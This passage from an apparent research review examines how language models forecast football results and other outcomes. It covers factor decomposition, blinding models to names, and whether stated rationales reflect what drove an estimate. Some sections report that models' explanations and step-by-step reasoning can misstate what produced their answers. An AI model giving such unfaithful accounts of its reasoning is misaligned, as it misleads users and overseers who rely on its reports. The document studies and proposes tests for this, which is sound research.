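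A factor can predict results well and still add nothing to a forecast that already takes it into account. Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, tested this without a language model, using 7,220 matches from Italy's top division, Serie A. One statistical model forecast results from each team's past goals. Pitcan combined its forecasts with the bookmakers' closing odds in a logarithmic pool, which for a yes/no event is a weighted average in log-odds:

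combined log-odds = (1 − w) × market log-odds + w × model log-odds.

The best weight w for the model was zero. A second model, based on shots on target, had a weight of 0.35 when combined with the goals model, so it contained information that the goals model lacked. When the second model was combined with the closing odds, its weight was also zero.

The goals model was still useful for anyone without the odds. Pitcan scored the forecasts for 2,660 matches with the ranked probability score, a version of the Brier score that treats a draw as lying between a home win and an away win. Forecasts based only on how often each result occurs scored 0.232, the goals model 0.197 and the odds 0.191, so the goals model achieved 84% of the odds' improvement over the simplest forecasts. Its home-win probabilities were also well calibrated, and it scored worse than the odds because it separated likely winners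 from unlikely ones less sharply. Pitcan's models had no information about injuries or other team news, which closing odds include.

The same pool could test PRISM by combining its forecast with the direct estimate instead of the market's. Nan and colleagues compared the two methods but did not combine them. On the hospital data, for example, PRISM could have a slightly lower AUROC than the direct estimates and still receive a positive weight if its errors differ from theirs. If PRISM's weight were zero on new cases, that would mean the factors added nothing to what the model already used in its direct answer.

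### People who analyse a game before predicting it

Asking people for their reasons can make their sports predictions worse. *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, a chapter in a guide to prediction contests, describes a study by Halberstadt and Levine (1999) in which self-described basketball experts predicted games in the last 16 of the American college tournament. Those who listed three reasons for each prediction picked 65.2% of the winners, while those who followed their gut feelings picked 70.4%. The betting favourites won 78.1% of the games. Halberstadt and Levine suggested that listing reasons brings to mind specific facts, which override the teams' general records.

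The groups differed by less than half a game out of eight, and that difference may not be reliable. Langbehn (2023), in *No Evidence That Reasoned Analysis Impairs the Accuracy*, tried to reproduce the result in five experiments and found no advantage for gut feelings.

There is much more evidence on predicting details first. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (Kelly, 2015) reports 19 experiments in which 10,895 people made 415,960 predictions about 724 professional games. People who first predicted details, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, were worse at picking the winner. Kelly ruled out fatigue and thinking too hard as explanations. Instead, people who had just thought about details seemed to do worse because they gave less weight to the most useful information, such as the teams' records and home advantage.

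Any method that spreads attention over a fixed list of factors risks underweighting the most important one. In PRISM's football forecasts, squad quality was one of five factors, although it is probably more useful for forecasting than the other four combined. A formula can still give it the largest weight, but only if the model changes its scores enough when it reads about the squads.

Betting data seem to support Kelly, but there is another possible explanation. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Deciding How to Bet, Less Detailed Information May Be Better* reports an analysis of 1.9 billion bets by Kwanho Suk and colleagues, in which people who bet on the exact score were worse at predicting a win, loss or draw than those who bet on the result. Even a perfect forecaster could show some of this difference, because the most likely single score is often 1–1 even when the home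 team's possible winning scores together make a home win the most likely result. In 150 English matches, the most likely score in Liang's statistical model implied the right result 32% of the time, while the result with the highest total probability in the same model was right 53% of the time. Kelly's participants predicted the winner separately, so this explanation does not apply to them in the same way.

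### Prompts that ask for base rates or steps

Language models may not share these human weaknesses. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested how asking for different kinds of analysis before a forecast affects its accuracy. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 100 yes/no questions about events in late 2024. Their training data ended before the answers were known. A control prompt asked only for a probability, and 37 others added an instruction. The table shows some of the results. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

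| Added instruction | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | | 13.4 points |
| Think in terms of frequencies | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 | 15.2 |
| Split the event into parts | +0.007 | 16.7 |
| Make a Fermi estimate (combine rough guesses) | +0.008 | 17.2 |
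| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| Propose, evaluate and select | +0.033 | 17.5 |

Only the last two changes were statistically significant in the main analysis, and both made the forecasts worse. In a simpler analysis, the frequency and base-rate prompts gave a small but statistically significant improvement. The standard error for splitting the event into parts was about 0.006, so splitting could improve accuracy slightly or reduce it moderately, but it is unlikely to improve accuracy by much.

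The Bayesian prompt produced the most extreme forecasts, which hurts accuracy when a model has little information about the answer. But overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because step-by-step reasoning moved forecasts almost as far from 50% as the worst prompt did and slightly improved them.

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and tried longer prompts. Combining the base-rate instruction with step-by-step reasoning had no effect. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, wrote another prompt that called for a first estimate, then two or three related statements with the odds of the event if each were true, and finally an overall estimate. This prompt made the Brier score 0.023 worse.

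That prompt leaves out some of the numbers the model would need. Suppose a team has a 50% chance of winning if its best striker plays, a 30% chance if he doesn't, and he is equally likely to play or miss the match. The overall chance is

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 30% = 40%.

With this prompt, a model has to estimate the 50% but not the 30% or the chance that the striker plays. If it considers mostly helpful conditions, its forecast could easily be too high. Forecasts with this prompt averaged 50%, while the individual models' averages over all the prompts ranged from 41.5% to 44.8%.

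In these experiments, the models split each question and combined the factors within a single answer, so the results don't rule out that combining the factors with a formula would improve accuracy. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

### When splitting is likely to help

Research on human estimates suggests that splitting helps most when a direct guess could be wildly wrong. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reanalysed two studies in which people estimated a quantity by multiplying estimates of its parts. This improved accuracy for nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers, but not for six others. A commenter on the forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* gives the example of the Earth's mass, which few people could guess directly to within a factor of a thousand but which is easy to calculate from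 a rough radius and density. By contrast, a team's chance of winning a football match usually lies between 15% and 70%, so a direct estimate is rarely far off.

The errors in the parts must also be fairly independent. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* includes a warning that multiplying parts is especially sensitive to correlated errors, and adding log-odds is the same operation as multiplying odds. If each of k contributions has an error with standard deviation s, and any two errors have a correlation of r, then the total has an error of

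s × √(k × (1 + (k − 1) × r)).

A forecast might have five factors, each with an error of 0.2, or about half a point on PRISM's ten-point scale. If the errors are independent, they combine to 0.45, which moves a 50% forecast by 11 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, they combine to 0.77, or 18 points. Overrating a club would correlate the errors because it affects several factors at once.

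PRISM's apple price forecasts, Nan and colleagues' only test on future events besides football, show how factors can overlap. PRISM gave Granny Smith apples a 9% chance of a price rise, and their price fell. It subtracted 0.74 for higher production and 0.66 for storage. But the storage summary had no figures for Granny Smith stocks, and it gave higher production as one reason to expect high stocks. PRISM has some protection against counting the same fact twice, because half of the backgrounds for storage already include production and the model can leave its score unchanged in those cases. This works only if the model detects the repetition.

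A second problem is that PRISM may score similar evidence inconsistently. The summaries for Granny Smith and Honeycrisp described nearly the same costs, with labour at about 60% of the total and fertiliser up 92% in a decade. PRISM added 0.26 to Honeycrisp's log-odds for these costs and subtracted 0.37 from Granny Smith's. Either sign is defensible, because rising costs can push prices up or reflect a market in which growers are already losing money. But if Granny Smith had received the same +0.26, its forecast would have been 16% instead of 9%.

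Splitting can help a weak model that judges the parts well but combines them badly, as Gemini may have done with the loans, but it can't help much if the model also misjudges the parts. Sun and colleagues found that less accurate models gained more from combining several answers, with a correlation of −0.43 between accuracy and gain for the paraphrases. Part of this is automatic, because a direct score that is low by bad luck leaves more room for improvement, and one near 1 leaves almost none. IDEA showed the opposite pattern, with hardly any gain for the smallest Qwen model.

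Which methods are practical depends on how many past cases are available. Sun and colleagues' regression needed at least 155 labelled examples, and without fitted weights the sub-questions did worse than a single direct answer on all three data sets. On MNLI, some sub-questions pointed towards yes and others towards no, so a plain average ranked the cases worse than chance. After the researchers reversed the scores that pointed the wrong way, the average still did much worse than the direct answer. PRISM avoids the problem of mixed directions because the model's output specifies whether each factor raises or lowers the estimate, but past cases are still needed to check whether the changes are the right size.

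With a few hundred past cases, a forecaster can combine the two methods by adding the direct estimate to the regression as another input beside the factors. The past results then determine how much weight each input gets. With only a few dozen cases, it is safer to keep the direct estimate and fit at most the two recalibration numbers, a and b. Even with 320 matches, Liang's single multiplier failed in the last 99.

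## Does the name alone move the estimate?

The direct estimate and PRISM's forecast for the Manchester City match differed in too many ways to show what the clubs' names contributed. A more direct test of the first view is to change only the names in the report and measure how far the estimate moves. If a model gives the home team a 65% chance when it is called Manchester City and 55% when it is called Team A, the name has added 0.42 to the log-odds. PRISM's forecast can't replace the Team A estimate because its questions include both clubs' names, even if most of the names' effect cancels out.

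Researchers have run experiments like this on genes, companies and an imaginary chess match, but apparently not on real sports fixtures.

### Genes and shares without their names

In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude rank genes as possible targets for cancer drugs. For each of four cancers, Claude received a table of 100 genes with seven numbers for each, such as how often the gene is mutated in that cancer, and chose the best 20. One version of the table gave the genes' names, and the other replaced them with codes such as Gene_088. Cuccarese ran the two versions in separate sessions and told Claude to use only the numbers supplied.

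On average, about three of the top 20 genes (16%) changed. The largest change was five genes, in glioblastoma, a brain cancer for which the numbers separated the genes least clearly. Well-known cancer genes tended to rise when Claude saw their names. PTEN went from 15th to 3rd in glioblastoma, and KRAS from 5th to 1st in bowel cancer. Some genes with strong numbers that are less well known in cancer research fell, including DPP8, from 3rd to 9th, and SCN1A, from 2nd to 11th. The names affected the rankings despite the instruction, much as the Qwen models kept using a factor they were told to ignore.

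Cuccarese does not claim that either set of rankings is more accurate. Both versions found all 11 targets of approved drugs, so they tied on that measure. Some of the changes may reflect sound knowledge. For example, SCN1A is best known for its role in epilepsy, which is a reason to doubt it as a target in bowel cancer.

A second experiment used about 500 large American companies from the S&P 500 index. Claude chose the 20 best-value shares from figures on price, growth, profitability and dividends, once with the companies' stock-market symbols and once without. Over five runs with different random seeds, an average of seven of the 20 choices differed between the two versions.

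Neither experiment measured how much Claude's choices vary when the prompt stays the same. Cuccarese ran each gene prompt once per version. In each of the five share runs, six to eight choices changed, but every run compared a named list with an unnamed one. If two runs with the same named table had only 15 of their 20 choices in common, ordinary variation could account for most of the seven changes.

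Consistent movement in one direction would be better evidence. The genes provide some, and the shares provide less. Cuccarese reports that the health insurers Elevance and Cigna rose in four of five runs when named, but a share that was equally likely to rise or fall would rise in at least four of five runs about 19% of the time, and many shares had the chance to do so. These insurers are also not the most famous companies in the index.

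### The same chess player under 40 names

In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) did measure ordinary variation. Among other things, they asked GPT-4 for the chance that a player would beat an opponent called Greg Baker in a chess tournament. They tried 40 names for the player that Americans tend to associate with Black or white men or women, and repeated the question 100 times for each name. The table shows the average answers.

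| Information about the player | Black men | White men | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Description of the player's skill | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Description and both players' ratings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

With only a description, the gap between the highest and lowest groups was 0.49 in log-odds. The 95% intervals around the group averages are at most about a percentage point wide, so chance can't explain the gap.

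It disappeared when the researchers added that the player had a rating of 1800 and Baker had 1600. The standard formula for chess ratings gives the stronger player

1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)) = 0.76,

which is exactly what GPT-4 answered for every group. (The formula counts a draw as half a win, so the real chance of winning is somewhat lower.)

Adding a number to a prompt can create a gap between the estimates for different names. Salinas and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a candidate's chance of winning a two-person race for Chicago's city council. The average was 43% for both Black-associated and white-associated names, with or without a description of the candidate's background. When the prompt added that the candidate had raised $300,000, the average rose to 45% for Black-associated names and 52% for white-associated names. No standard formula converts campaign money into a probability, so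 GPT-4 had to judge what the figure meant, and its judgment varied with the name.

A football preview is more like the campaign figures than the chess ratings, because it has numbers, such as four wins in 12 meetings, but no agreed way to turn them into a chance of winning. Names could therefore affect how a model uses those numbers. But the chess names suggest race and gender, not a sporting record, and GPT-4 is an old model, so the size of the effect may be quite different for football clubs and current models.

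### What else masking removes

Hiding a name can make a forecast worse if the name helps the model understand the rest of the text. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. At a struggling retailer the layoffs suggest deeper trouble, but at a very profitable technology company they may be a sign of careful cost control. The two announcements look the same once the name and the number are hidden.

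The researchers tested this on 2,488 earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts. GPT-4o-mini read each transcript and estimated the chance that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit within a year. All the calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have remembered the outcomes. The researchers also made two masked versions of each transcript. In one, a program replaced names, numbers, dates and places with labels. In the other, a language model masked the text and reworded it where necessary, for up to three rounds, stopping once another model could no longer identify the company or the date.

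Estimates from the original transcripts predicted downgrades better than estimates from the masked versions. A one-standard-deviation increase in the estimate was associated with a 6.1 percentage point increase in downgrade risk for the original text, compared with 4.7 and 4.9 points for the masked versions. When a regression included both the original estimate and a masked one, the masked estimate added no detectable predictive power.

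To find out why, Wu and colleagues had the model score each transcript on ten factors from S&P's own rating method and support each score with an exact quotation. The loss came through two channels:

- **Changed evidence.** After masking, the model cited a different passage for a factor or found none. For competitive position, only 34% of the original quotations survived the simpler masking.
- **Changed reading.** The model cited the same passage but gave it a different score, usually a more pessimistic one. Under the simpler masking, scores for debt and liquidity rose by three to four percentage points.

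The researchers then built versions of the overall score in which only the evidence or only the reading changed, and measured how well each predicted downgrades. Using Shapley values, they attributed about 41% of the loss to changed evidence and about 59% to changed reading.

Both methods also hid numbers, so this isn't the effect of the name alone. A further experiment came closer to isolating that effect by masking everything except one type of information.

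| Type of information left visible | Rise in downgrade risk per standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All (original text) | 6.1 |
| Numbers and dates | 5.8 |
| Names of companies, people and groups | 5.8 |
| Products, events, laws and similar | 5.1 |
| Places | 4.9 |
| None (fully masked) | 4.7 |

Showing the names added 1.1 points when the numbers were hidden. When the numbers were visible, showing names, places and everything else together added only 0.3. These differences are imprecise, but they suggest that names and numbers give the model much of the same information, perhaps because it associates a company's name with its size and financial soundness.

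Kim and Lim (2026), in *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions*, found a similar result when they hid names but kept most of the numbers. They used a Qwen model to score 41,640 analysts' reports from one brokerage on ten questions, such as whether the analyst expected profits to grow. They used these scores in a regression to distinguish reports that raised the analyst's target share price from those that cut it. The regression's AUROC was 0.860 whether they hid nothing, only the company or only the target price, and 0.859 when they hid both. Kim and Lim point out that individual scores may still have changed. A company's reputation also has little chance to affect the scores in this task, because the model only has to report an opinion the analyst has already written down.

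Masking may also fail to hide the name. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to identify the companies, it named 67% of them after the simpler masking and 9% after the more thorough one. Yet downgrade predictions were about equally accurate with either version, and restoring the names to the simpler version improved them. A model may therefore make little use of a company's identity even when it could work it out if asked.

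### When a shift is an error

Judging whether a name had too large an effect requires comparing estimates with outcomes, and in at least one study hiding the names seemed to help. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's shares. They then simulated buying the shares after good news and betting against them after bad news. In a second version, they replaced the company's name and products with "Blahblahblah".

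For headlines from 2015 to September 2021, a period covered by the model's training data, the masked version produced higher returns, even though the model might have remembered what happened next. Glasserman and Lin call this a distraction effect, in which the model's general knowledge of a company interferes with how it reads news about that company. The evidence from later headlines is weaker. Among large companies, masking raised the average daily return from 0.06% to 0.12%, a borderline statistically significant difference. In a broader set of companies, it lowered the return from 0.16% to 0.11%, which could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues tested headlines with a later model and found that the original versions predicted returns better.

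Even if forecasts were clearly more accurate with the name shown, that wouldn't show that the model gives names the right weight. Suppose a famous name should add 0.3 to the log-odds. Hiding it leaves an error of 0.3. If the model adds 0.5 when the name is shown, the error is 0.2, so the forecast is better even though it overweights the name. Hiding the name helps only if the model would otherwise add more than 0.6, twice the proper weight, or move the estimate in the wrong direction. Hiding the name usually removes other useful information too, so in practice the model's error would have to be even larger for hiding it to help.

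The downgrade study is therefore compatible with a moderate bias towards famous companies. It shows that ignoring names would make the estimates worse, at least when the numbers are missing too.

### A test for football

No one seems to have completed a test of this kind on sports forecasts. *Moneyball with LLMs* (2025) replaces players' names in cricket and basketball commentary with invented names or labels, but the task is to summarise the commentary in tables. In Logic's *Three Years Of Predicting Football with LLMs*, the developer of a bot that picks winners in American football suggests giving it anonymised news about "Team A" and "Team B", because it has learned that the New England Patriots have a history of winning. The bot had just picked the Patriots, who were underdogs, to win the Super Bowl, and they lost. One game can't show whether the bot is biased, but the proposed experiment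 would be a good test.

A football version could use previews of matches played after the model's training data ended. The researchers would replace the names of players, managers, stadiums and past opponents in each preview with descriptions, such as "the first-choice striker", but keep the statistics. They would then make three versions of each preview that differ only in the names of the two clubs. The estimates in this table are invented.

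| Version | Home team's name | Estimated chance of a home win | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Manchester City | 65% | +0.62 |
| Swapped | Tottenham | 45% | −0.20 |
| Masked | Team A | 50% | 0.00 |

The swapped version attaches Tottenham's name to City's facts and City's name to Tottenham's. If the effects of facts and names add in log-odds, the real estimate is facts + names and the swapped estimate is facts − names. Half the difference between them is the effect of the names, here 0.41. Their average is the effect of the facts, here 0.21, which corresponds to a 55% chance. The masked estimate should also be about 55%. If it's 50% instead, masking has changed something besides reputation, perhaps because the model's estimates stay closer to 50% when the teams are unnamed. Running the original preview as well would show how much the rewriting changed the estimate.

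The labels should keep the teams distinct. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück et al., 2026) found that consistent labels worked much better than replacing every name with the same marker, and that telling the model about the masking didn't help. The home side should be Team A in half the runs and Team B in the other half, in case the labels suggest which team is better.

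In a separate session, the model should also try to name both clubs from the masked preview. In a league of 20 clubs, random guessing would identify the home team 5% of the time. If the model does much better, the researchers can remove the details that reveal the clubs, or compare the masked estimates for matches it identified with those for matches it didn't. As the earnings calls suggest, a correct guess shows that the model could have used the club's identity in its estimate, but it may not have done so.

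The results of the real matches would then show whether the names had the right weight. The researchers would fit a logistic regression to them:

log-odds of a home win = a + b × facts + c × names.

If b and c are both close to 1, the model weighs facts and names correctly. If b is 1 and c is 0.5, it gives names twice the weight it should, as the first view predicts. If both are 0.5, the model is overconfident in general. If c is above 1, the model gives names too little weight.

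Shianifar and Faiud recommend collecting several independent forecasts under the same conditions and publishing the protocol and scoring rules in advance. Repetition is especially important here because random variation can look like bias. Suppose the effect of the names varies between matches with a standard deviation of 0.40, and repeated answers to the same question vary by the same amount. With one run per version, noise in the measured effect would lower c from 1 to about 0.67, as if the model gave names one and a half times their proper weight. Averaging ten runs per version would raise it to 0.95.

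Under these assumptions, a test would need about 890 matches to have an 80% chance of telling c = 0.5 from c = 1. If the facts accounted for half of the variation in the name effect, the number would double to about 1,800, or nearly two seasons of the Spanish, English and German top divisions combined. Again, using market probabilities instead of results could reduce the number of matches needed.

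The researchers could measure the name effect without waiting for a season's results. By asking about the real and swapped versions of each of 50 matches ten times, for 1,000 questions in all, they could estimate the average effect in those matches to within about 0.03 in log-odds. An average close to zero for matches between a famous club and a lesser-known one would be strong evidence against the first view.

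## Do the stated reasons show what moved the estimate?

Nan and colleagues compared the stated reasons for GPT-5-mini's two forecasts of the match and inferred that the model relied on an impression. They did not measure how much Manchester City's name added to the direct estimate.

The rationale for the direct estimate of 65% has four points. City are at home, have the better squad and won their last game 4–0. They are missing two midfielders, and two more players are doubtful. Tottenham are also missing important players but still have dangerous forwards. Finally, Tottenham have troubled City recently, but "on balance City at home are still favorites".

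PRISM's five summaries make nearly the same points as the direct rationale, including the main arguments against City. The difference is that the direct rationale doesn't give the size of each effect. "Weakens City's midfield" could describe an effect of −0.05 in log-odds as well as PRISM's −0.45.

We can't tell from those four points how the model reached its estimate. It could have weighed every drawback correctly, or it could have taken 65% from City's reputation and added the drawbacks for completeness.

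Whether a stated reason could have influenced the estimate also depends on where it appears in the answer. A language model writes its output in order, so a reason that follows a number can't have helped to produce it, unless the model had already worked through the same reason privately. GPT-5-mini listed its points before it stated the probability, so they could have influenced the number. In the World Cup study by Schröder and colleagues, the required format put the reason after all the probabilities. Such an after-the-fact explanation may still be accurate.

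### What World Cup rationales mention

Schröder and colleagues analysed 1,456 of these rationales. Each of the seven models gave two for each of the 104 matches, one with search and one without. All came from forecasts made 24 hours before kick-off with the prompt that asked for probabilities first. They chose nine categories in advance: betting odds, recent form, injuries or line-ups, rankings or team strength, tactics, venue or travel, tournament context, explicit sources, and unsupported generic claims.

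A keyword list and a language model, GLM 5.2, separately labelled every rationale. GLM was not told which model had written a text or how the match had ended. A person then labelled 196 of the texts without seeing the other labels. The final figures use the human labels for those texts and GLM's for the other 1,260.

| Category | Change in share of rationales with search (percentage points) |
|---|---|
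| Recent form | +68.0 |
| Betting odds | +60.2 |
| Injuries or line-ups | +53.0 |
| Unsupported claims | −18.1 |

All seven models changed in the same directions. For seven of the nine categories, GLM agreed with the human auditor on at least 89.8% of the texts. The figure for unsupported claims is less reliable. GLM and the auditor agreed on 83.2% of texts, but their kappa was only 0.10, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When few texts contain such a claim, two annotators can agree on most texts without flagging the same ones. The human labels alone still showed a fall in unsupported claims.

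Rankings or team strength is the category that matters most for the first view. Schröder and colleagues chart its share with and without search but don't state the percentages. Even a share of 100% would be hard to interpret, because almost any sensible rationale for a football forecast includes a judgment about which team is better.

They also warn that the rationales do not establish which information influenced a forecast. The labels record only whether a rationale mentions a subject, and the models had not always looked that subject up. When search was available, the records show a search for 84.5% of forecasts overall, but for only 48.4% of one model's forecasts. Search also changed the rationales much more than the accuracy. It added mentions of form to about two thirds of the rationales and mentions of odds to more than half, while the Brier score improved by 4.3%.

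In the other World Cup study, Gemini rarely cited the market, but its forecasts followed the market closely. Its rationales don't show whether it used odds without mentioning them or reached similar numbers from what it knew about the teams.

### Mentioning something out of habit

A model may also mention some subjects almost every time, whether or not they matter in the case at hand. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, allow for this when they treat rationales as data. They had a language model compare many pairs of items, such as job applicants' cover letters, and name the qualities on which the two differed. In their formula,

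odds of a mention = e^γ × (e^Δ + e^−Δ).

Here Δ is the difference between the two items on a quality, and γ is the model's general readiness to mention that quality.

Suppose a model comparing football teams has a γ of 1 for squad quality and −2 for goalkeeping. It would mention squad quality in 84% of comparisons between teams with equal squads, and in 95% when Δ is 2. For goalkeeping, it would do so in 21% of comparisons between teams with equal goalkeepers, and in 50% when Δ is 2. A mention of goalkeeping is therefore decent evidence of a real difference, but a mention of squad quality is hardly any evidence. Estimating γ takes many comparisons, so it can't be done from a single rationale.

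A model may name the right qualities but weigh them poorly. Arnaudo and colleagues applied their method to ChangeMyView, an online forum where people mark the replies that changed their minds. By comparing 300 exchanges, they identified 29 qualities, such as concrete illustrations and a confrontational tone. A language model scored other exchanges on these qualities, and a regression fitted to real outcomes combined the scores. In 800 test pairs, the regression picked the more persuasive reply 62.6% of the time, compared with 56.9% when a language model chose directly. Always choosing the longer reply would have been right 59.3% of the time. As with the doctors who examined biopsies, the model's observations were more useful than its overall judgment.

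### Self-explanations and measured effects

One way to check a model's explanation is to measure what changes its answer. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) did this for three fairly small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model read 21 facts about a loan and estimated the chance that the borrower would repay it.

The researchers measured each fact's effect with SHAP, a common tool for estimating Shapley values. It swaps some of a loan's details for those of typical loans, in varying combinations, and records how the estimate changes. This took about 440 queries per loan, or about 110,000 per model for the 250 loans they examined.

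For the self-explanations, they asked each model in a separate prompt whether a given feature would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all. They compare the answers with the measured effects for two features:

- **Debt-to-income ratio.** All three models answered that it has a negative effect. The measurements generally agreed, except that in Gemma's estimates high ratios seemed to raise the chance of repayment.
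- **Sub-grade, the lender's own risk rating.** All three models' answers matched the measured effects, with worse ratings lowering the estimate.

The models' answers therefore matched the measurements in five of six comparisons and partly conflicted with them in the sixth. The paper's abstract states that the self-explanations often fail to match the measured effects, but these results better fit its detailed analysis, which states that they often match.

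This was an easy test, however. It is common knowledge in lending that heavy debts make repayment less likely, so a model could answer correctly without drawing on how it makes its own estimates. The models also had to give only the direction of the effect. The debt-to-income ratio moved Llama's estimates by 2.7 percentage points on average and Qwen's by 0.6, yet both gave the same answer. AlMarri and colleagues also had the models explain each loan estimate, which is closer to the football rationales, but they report no agreement rate for those explanations.

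Earlier studies give further reasons for caution. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that the step-by-step reasoning a model writes can mislead readers about how it reached its answer. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues (2025) studied models' explanations of what would have to change for them to answer differently, and found that models can struggle to work out how one fact affects another.

### What a factor-based reason guarantees

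In a regression, the stated weights produce the number. If a formula adds 0.80 to the log-odds for squad quality, removing that term lowers the total by exactly 0.80. A user of IDEA can remove a factor in this way by setting its weight to zero. When a rationale is given in words, there is no guarantee that the stated reasons produced the estimate.

PRISM's contributions offer the same guarantee for PRISM's own forecast. They add up to the 44% for City, but they don't explain the 65%. The difference is even clearer for one hospital patient, whom PRISM gave a 79% chance of returning within 30 days. The direct estimate was 35%. The eight contributions explain why PRISM's forecast was high, and anyone who used them to explain the direct estimate would be explaining why a low number was high. (The patient did return.)

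The guarantee also covers only the size of each factor's contribution. We know that the head-to-head summary lowered City's log-odds by 0.41, but not why. The model may have been responding to the 4–0 defeat, the League Cup defeat or something about Tottenham's name. Each contribution comes from small direct estimates, which are as hard to explain as a direct estimate of the overall probability.

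A factor's contribution also depends on what the case is compared with, such as the reference person for the patient records. One factor in the heart disease data was ST depression, a heart-trace reading that is usually higher when the heart is short of blood. The reference person's reading was 0.8. Nan and colleagues give the contributions for four patients.

| Patient's reading | Contribution (log-odds) |
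|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.59 |
| 0.2 | −0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 | +0.44 |

The reference value is enough to explain why the sign changes, because the contributions rise steadily with the readings. Nan and colleagues suggest instead that the factor interacts with the patients' other details. With a reference of 0.0, the other three readings would probably have positive contributions. Similarly, a contribution of zero may mean only that the patient matches the reference person, even if the factor is important.

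The choice of factors also matters. The loan data in AlMarri and colleagues' study contain both a grade from A to G and a sub-grade from A1 to G5, which includes the grade. The next table gives the average size of each one's effect on the estimated probability for the three language models and for LightGBM, a statistical model trained on real loan outcomes.

| Feature | LightGBM | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
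|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| Sub-grade | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| **Sum** | **0.075** | **0.125** | **0.103** | **0.029** |

Gemma relied on the lender's rating six times as much as LightGBM did when judged by the grade alone, but less than twice as much when both features were included. A football forecast has the same problem if reputation affects squad quality, recent form and head-to-head record. Reputation's contribution through each factor could look modest even if its total contribution was far too large.

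A Shapley value averages a fact's effect over many combinations of the other facts, so it usually differs from the effect of removing that fact from the full report. The log-odds in this table are invented.

| Two facts in a match report | Effect of one alone | Effect of both | Shapley value of each | Rise in log-odds when one is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same injury, reported twice | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
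| Injuries to two players who could replace each other | −0.10 | −0.90 | −0.45 | 0.80 |

Removing one of the duplicate reports changes nothing because the other is still there, whereas removing one of the two linked injuries nearly solves the team's problem. The Shapley value divides the joint effect equally in both cases. This is a reasonable way to share credit, but someone who wants to know what would happen if a player recovered needs the last column.

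### Removing a fact and asking again

The most direct way to check a stated reason is to change the fact it cites and ask the model again. One claim in *WC2026-Agents*, the data set from the study with four assistants, could be tested this way. An assistant had given Canada a 55% chance of beating Bosnia and Herzegovina, and the match was a draw. Asked afterwards what it had overweighted, it named the home crowd and Canada's run of matches without conceding, "which I leaned on to push the win probability to 0.55". If the assistant still gave Canada 55% without those two facts, the claim would be wrong.

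To run the test, the researchers should supply all the facts in the prompt and turn off web search, since a model that can search may find a fact that has been removed. They first ask the model for a probability and for the number of percentage points each reason added or subtracted. They then change one fact at a time and repeat the question in new sessions. The table shows a possible result for the Manchester City match, with invented estimates and an original forecast of 65%.

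| Fact in the report | Replacement | New estimate | Measured effect of the fact | Effect the model claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two City midfielders are out | Both are fit | 66% | −1 point | −8 points |
| City won 4 of the last 12 meetings | City won 7 of the 12 | 72% | −7 points | −4 points |
| City have the deeper squad | The squads are equally deep | 58% | +7 points | +10 points |
| Early kick-off | Evening kick-off | 65% | 0 points | 0 points |

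In this example, the midfield injuries barely affect the estimate, despite their prominence in the rationale. The head-to-head record affects it more than the rationale indicates. These findings would show how the model used the facts in this match. Checking whether it used them correctly would require match results or market probabilities.

Replacing a fact is usually better than deleting it. Nan and colleagues filled gaps in patient records with the reference person's details, since a model may overestimate a risk merely because some information is "unknown". Leaving injuries out of a match report could have a similar effect. Researchers can also reverse a fact, for example by making Tottenham's squad the deeper one. If the stated reason did affect the estimate, reversing the fact should usually move the estimate in the same direction as a neutral replacement, but further.

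The rest of the report has to stay consistent with the change. The Football365 preview ended by recommending a bet on Tottenham, so a reader could infer that City had problems even if the report listed no injuries. The researchers should also change related facts together, such as both midfield absences, as the table of linked facts shows.

Each version needs repeated runs because the answers vary. If their standard deviation is 0.40 in log-odds, as in the invented name-swap test, about 23 runs per version give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.33, the size of the head-to-head effect above. The same chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 would require about 250 runs per version.

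The test can also cover cues missing from the rationale. For example, swapping the clubs' names, as in the previous section, measures the effect of reputation. If the names move the estimate a lot while the listed injuries and results hardly move it, the first view is right about how the model reached its estimate, though the estimate may still be accurate.

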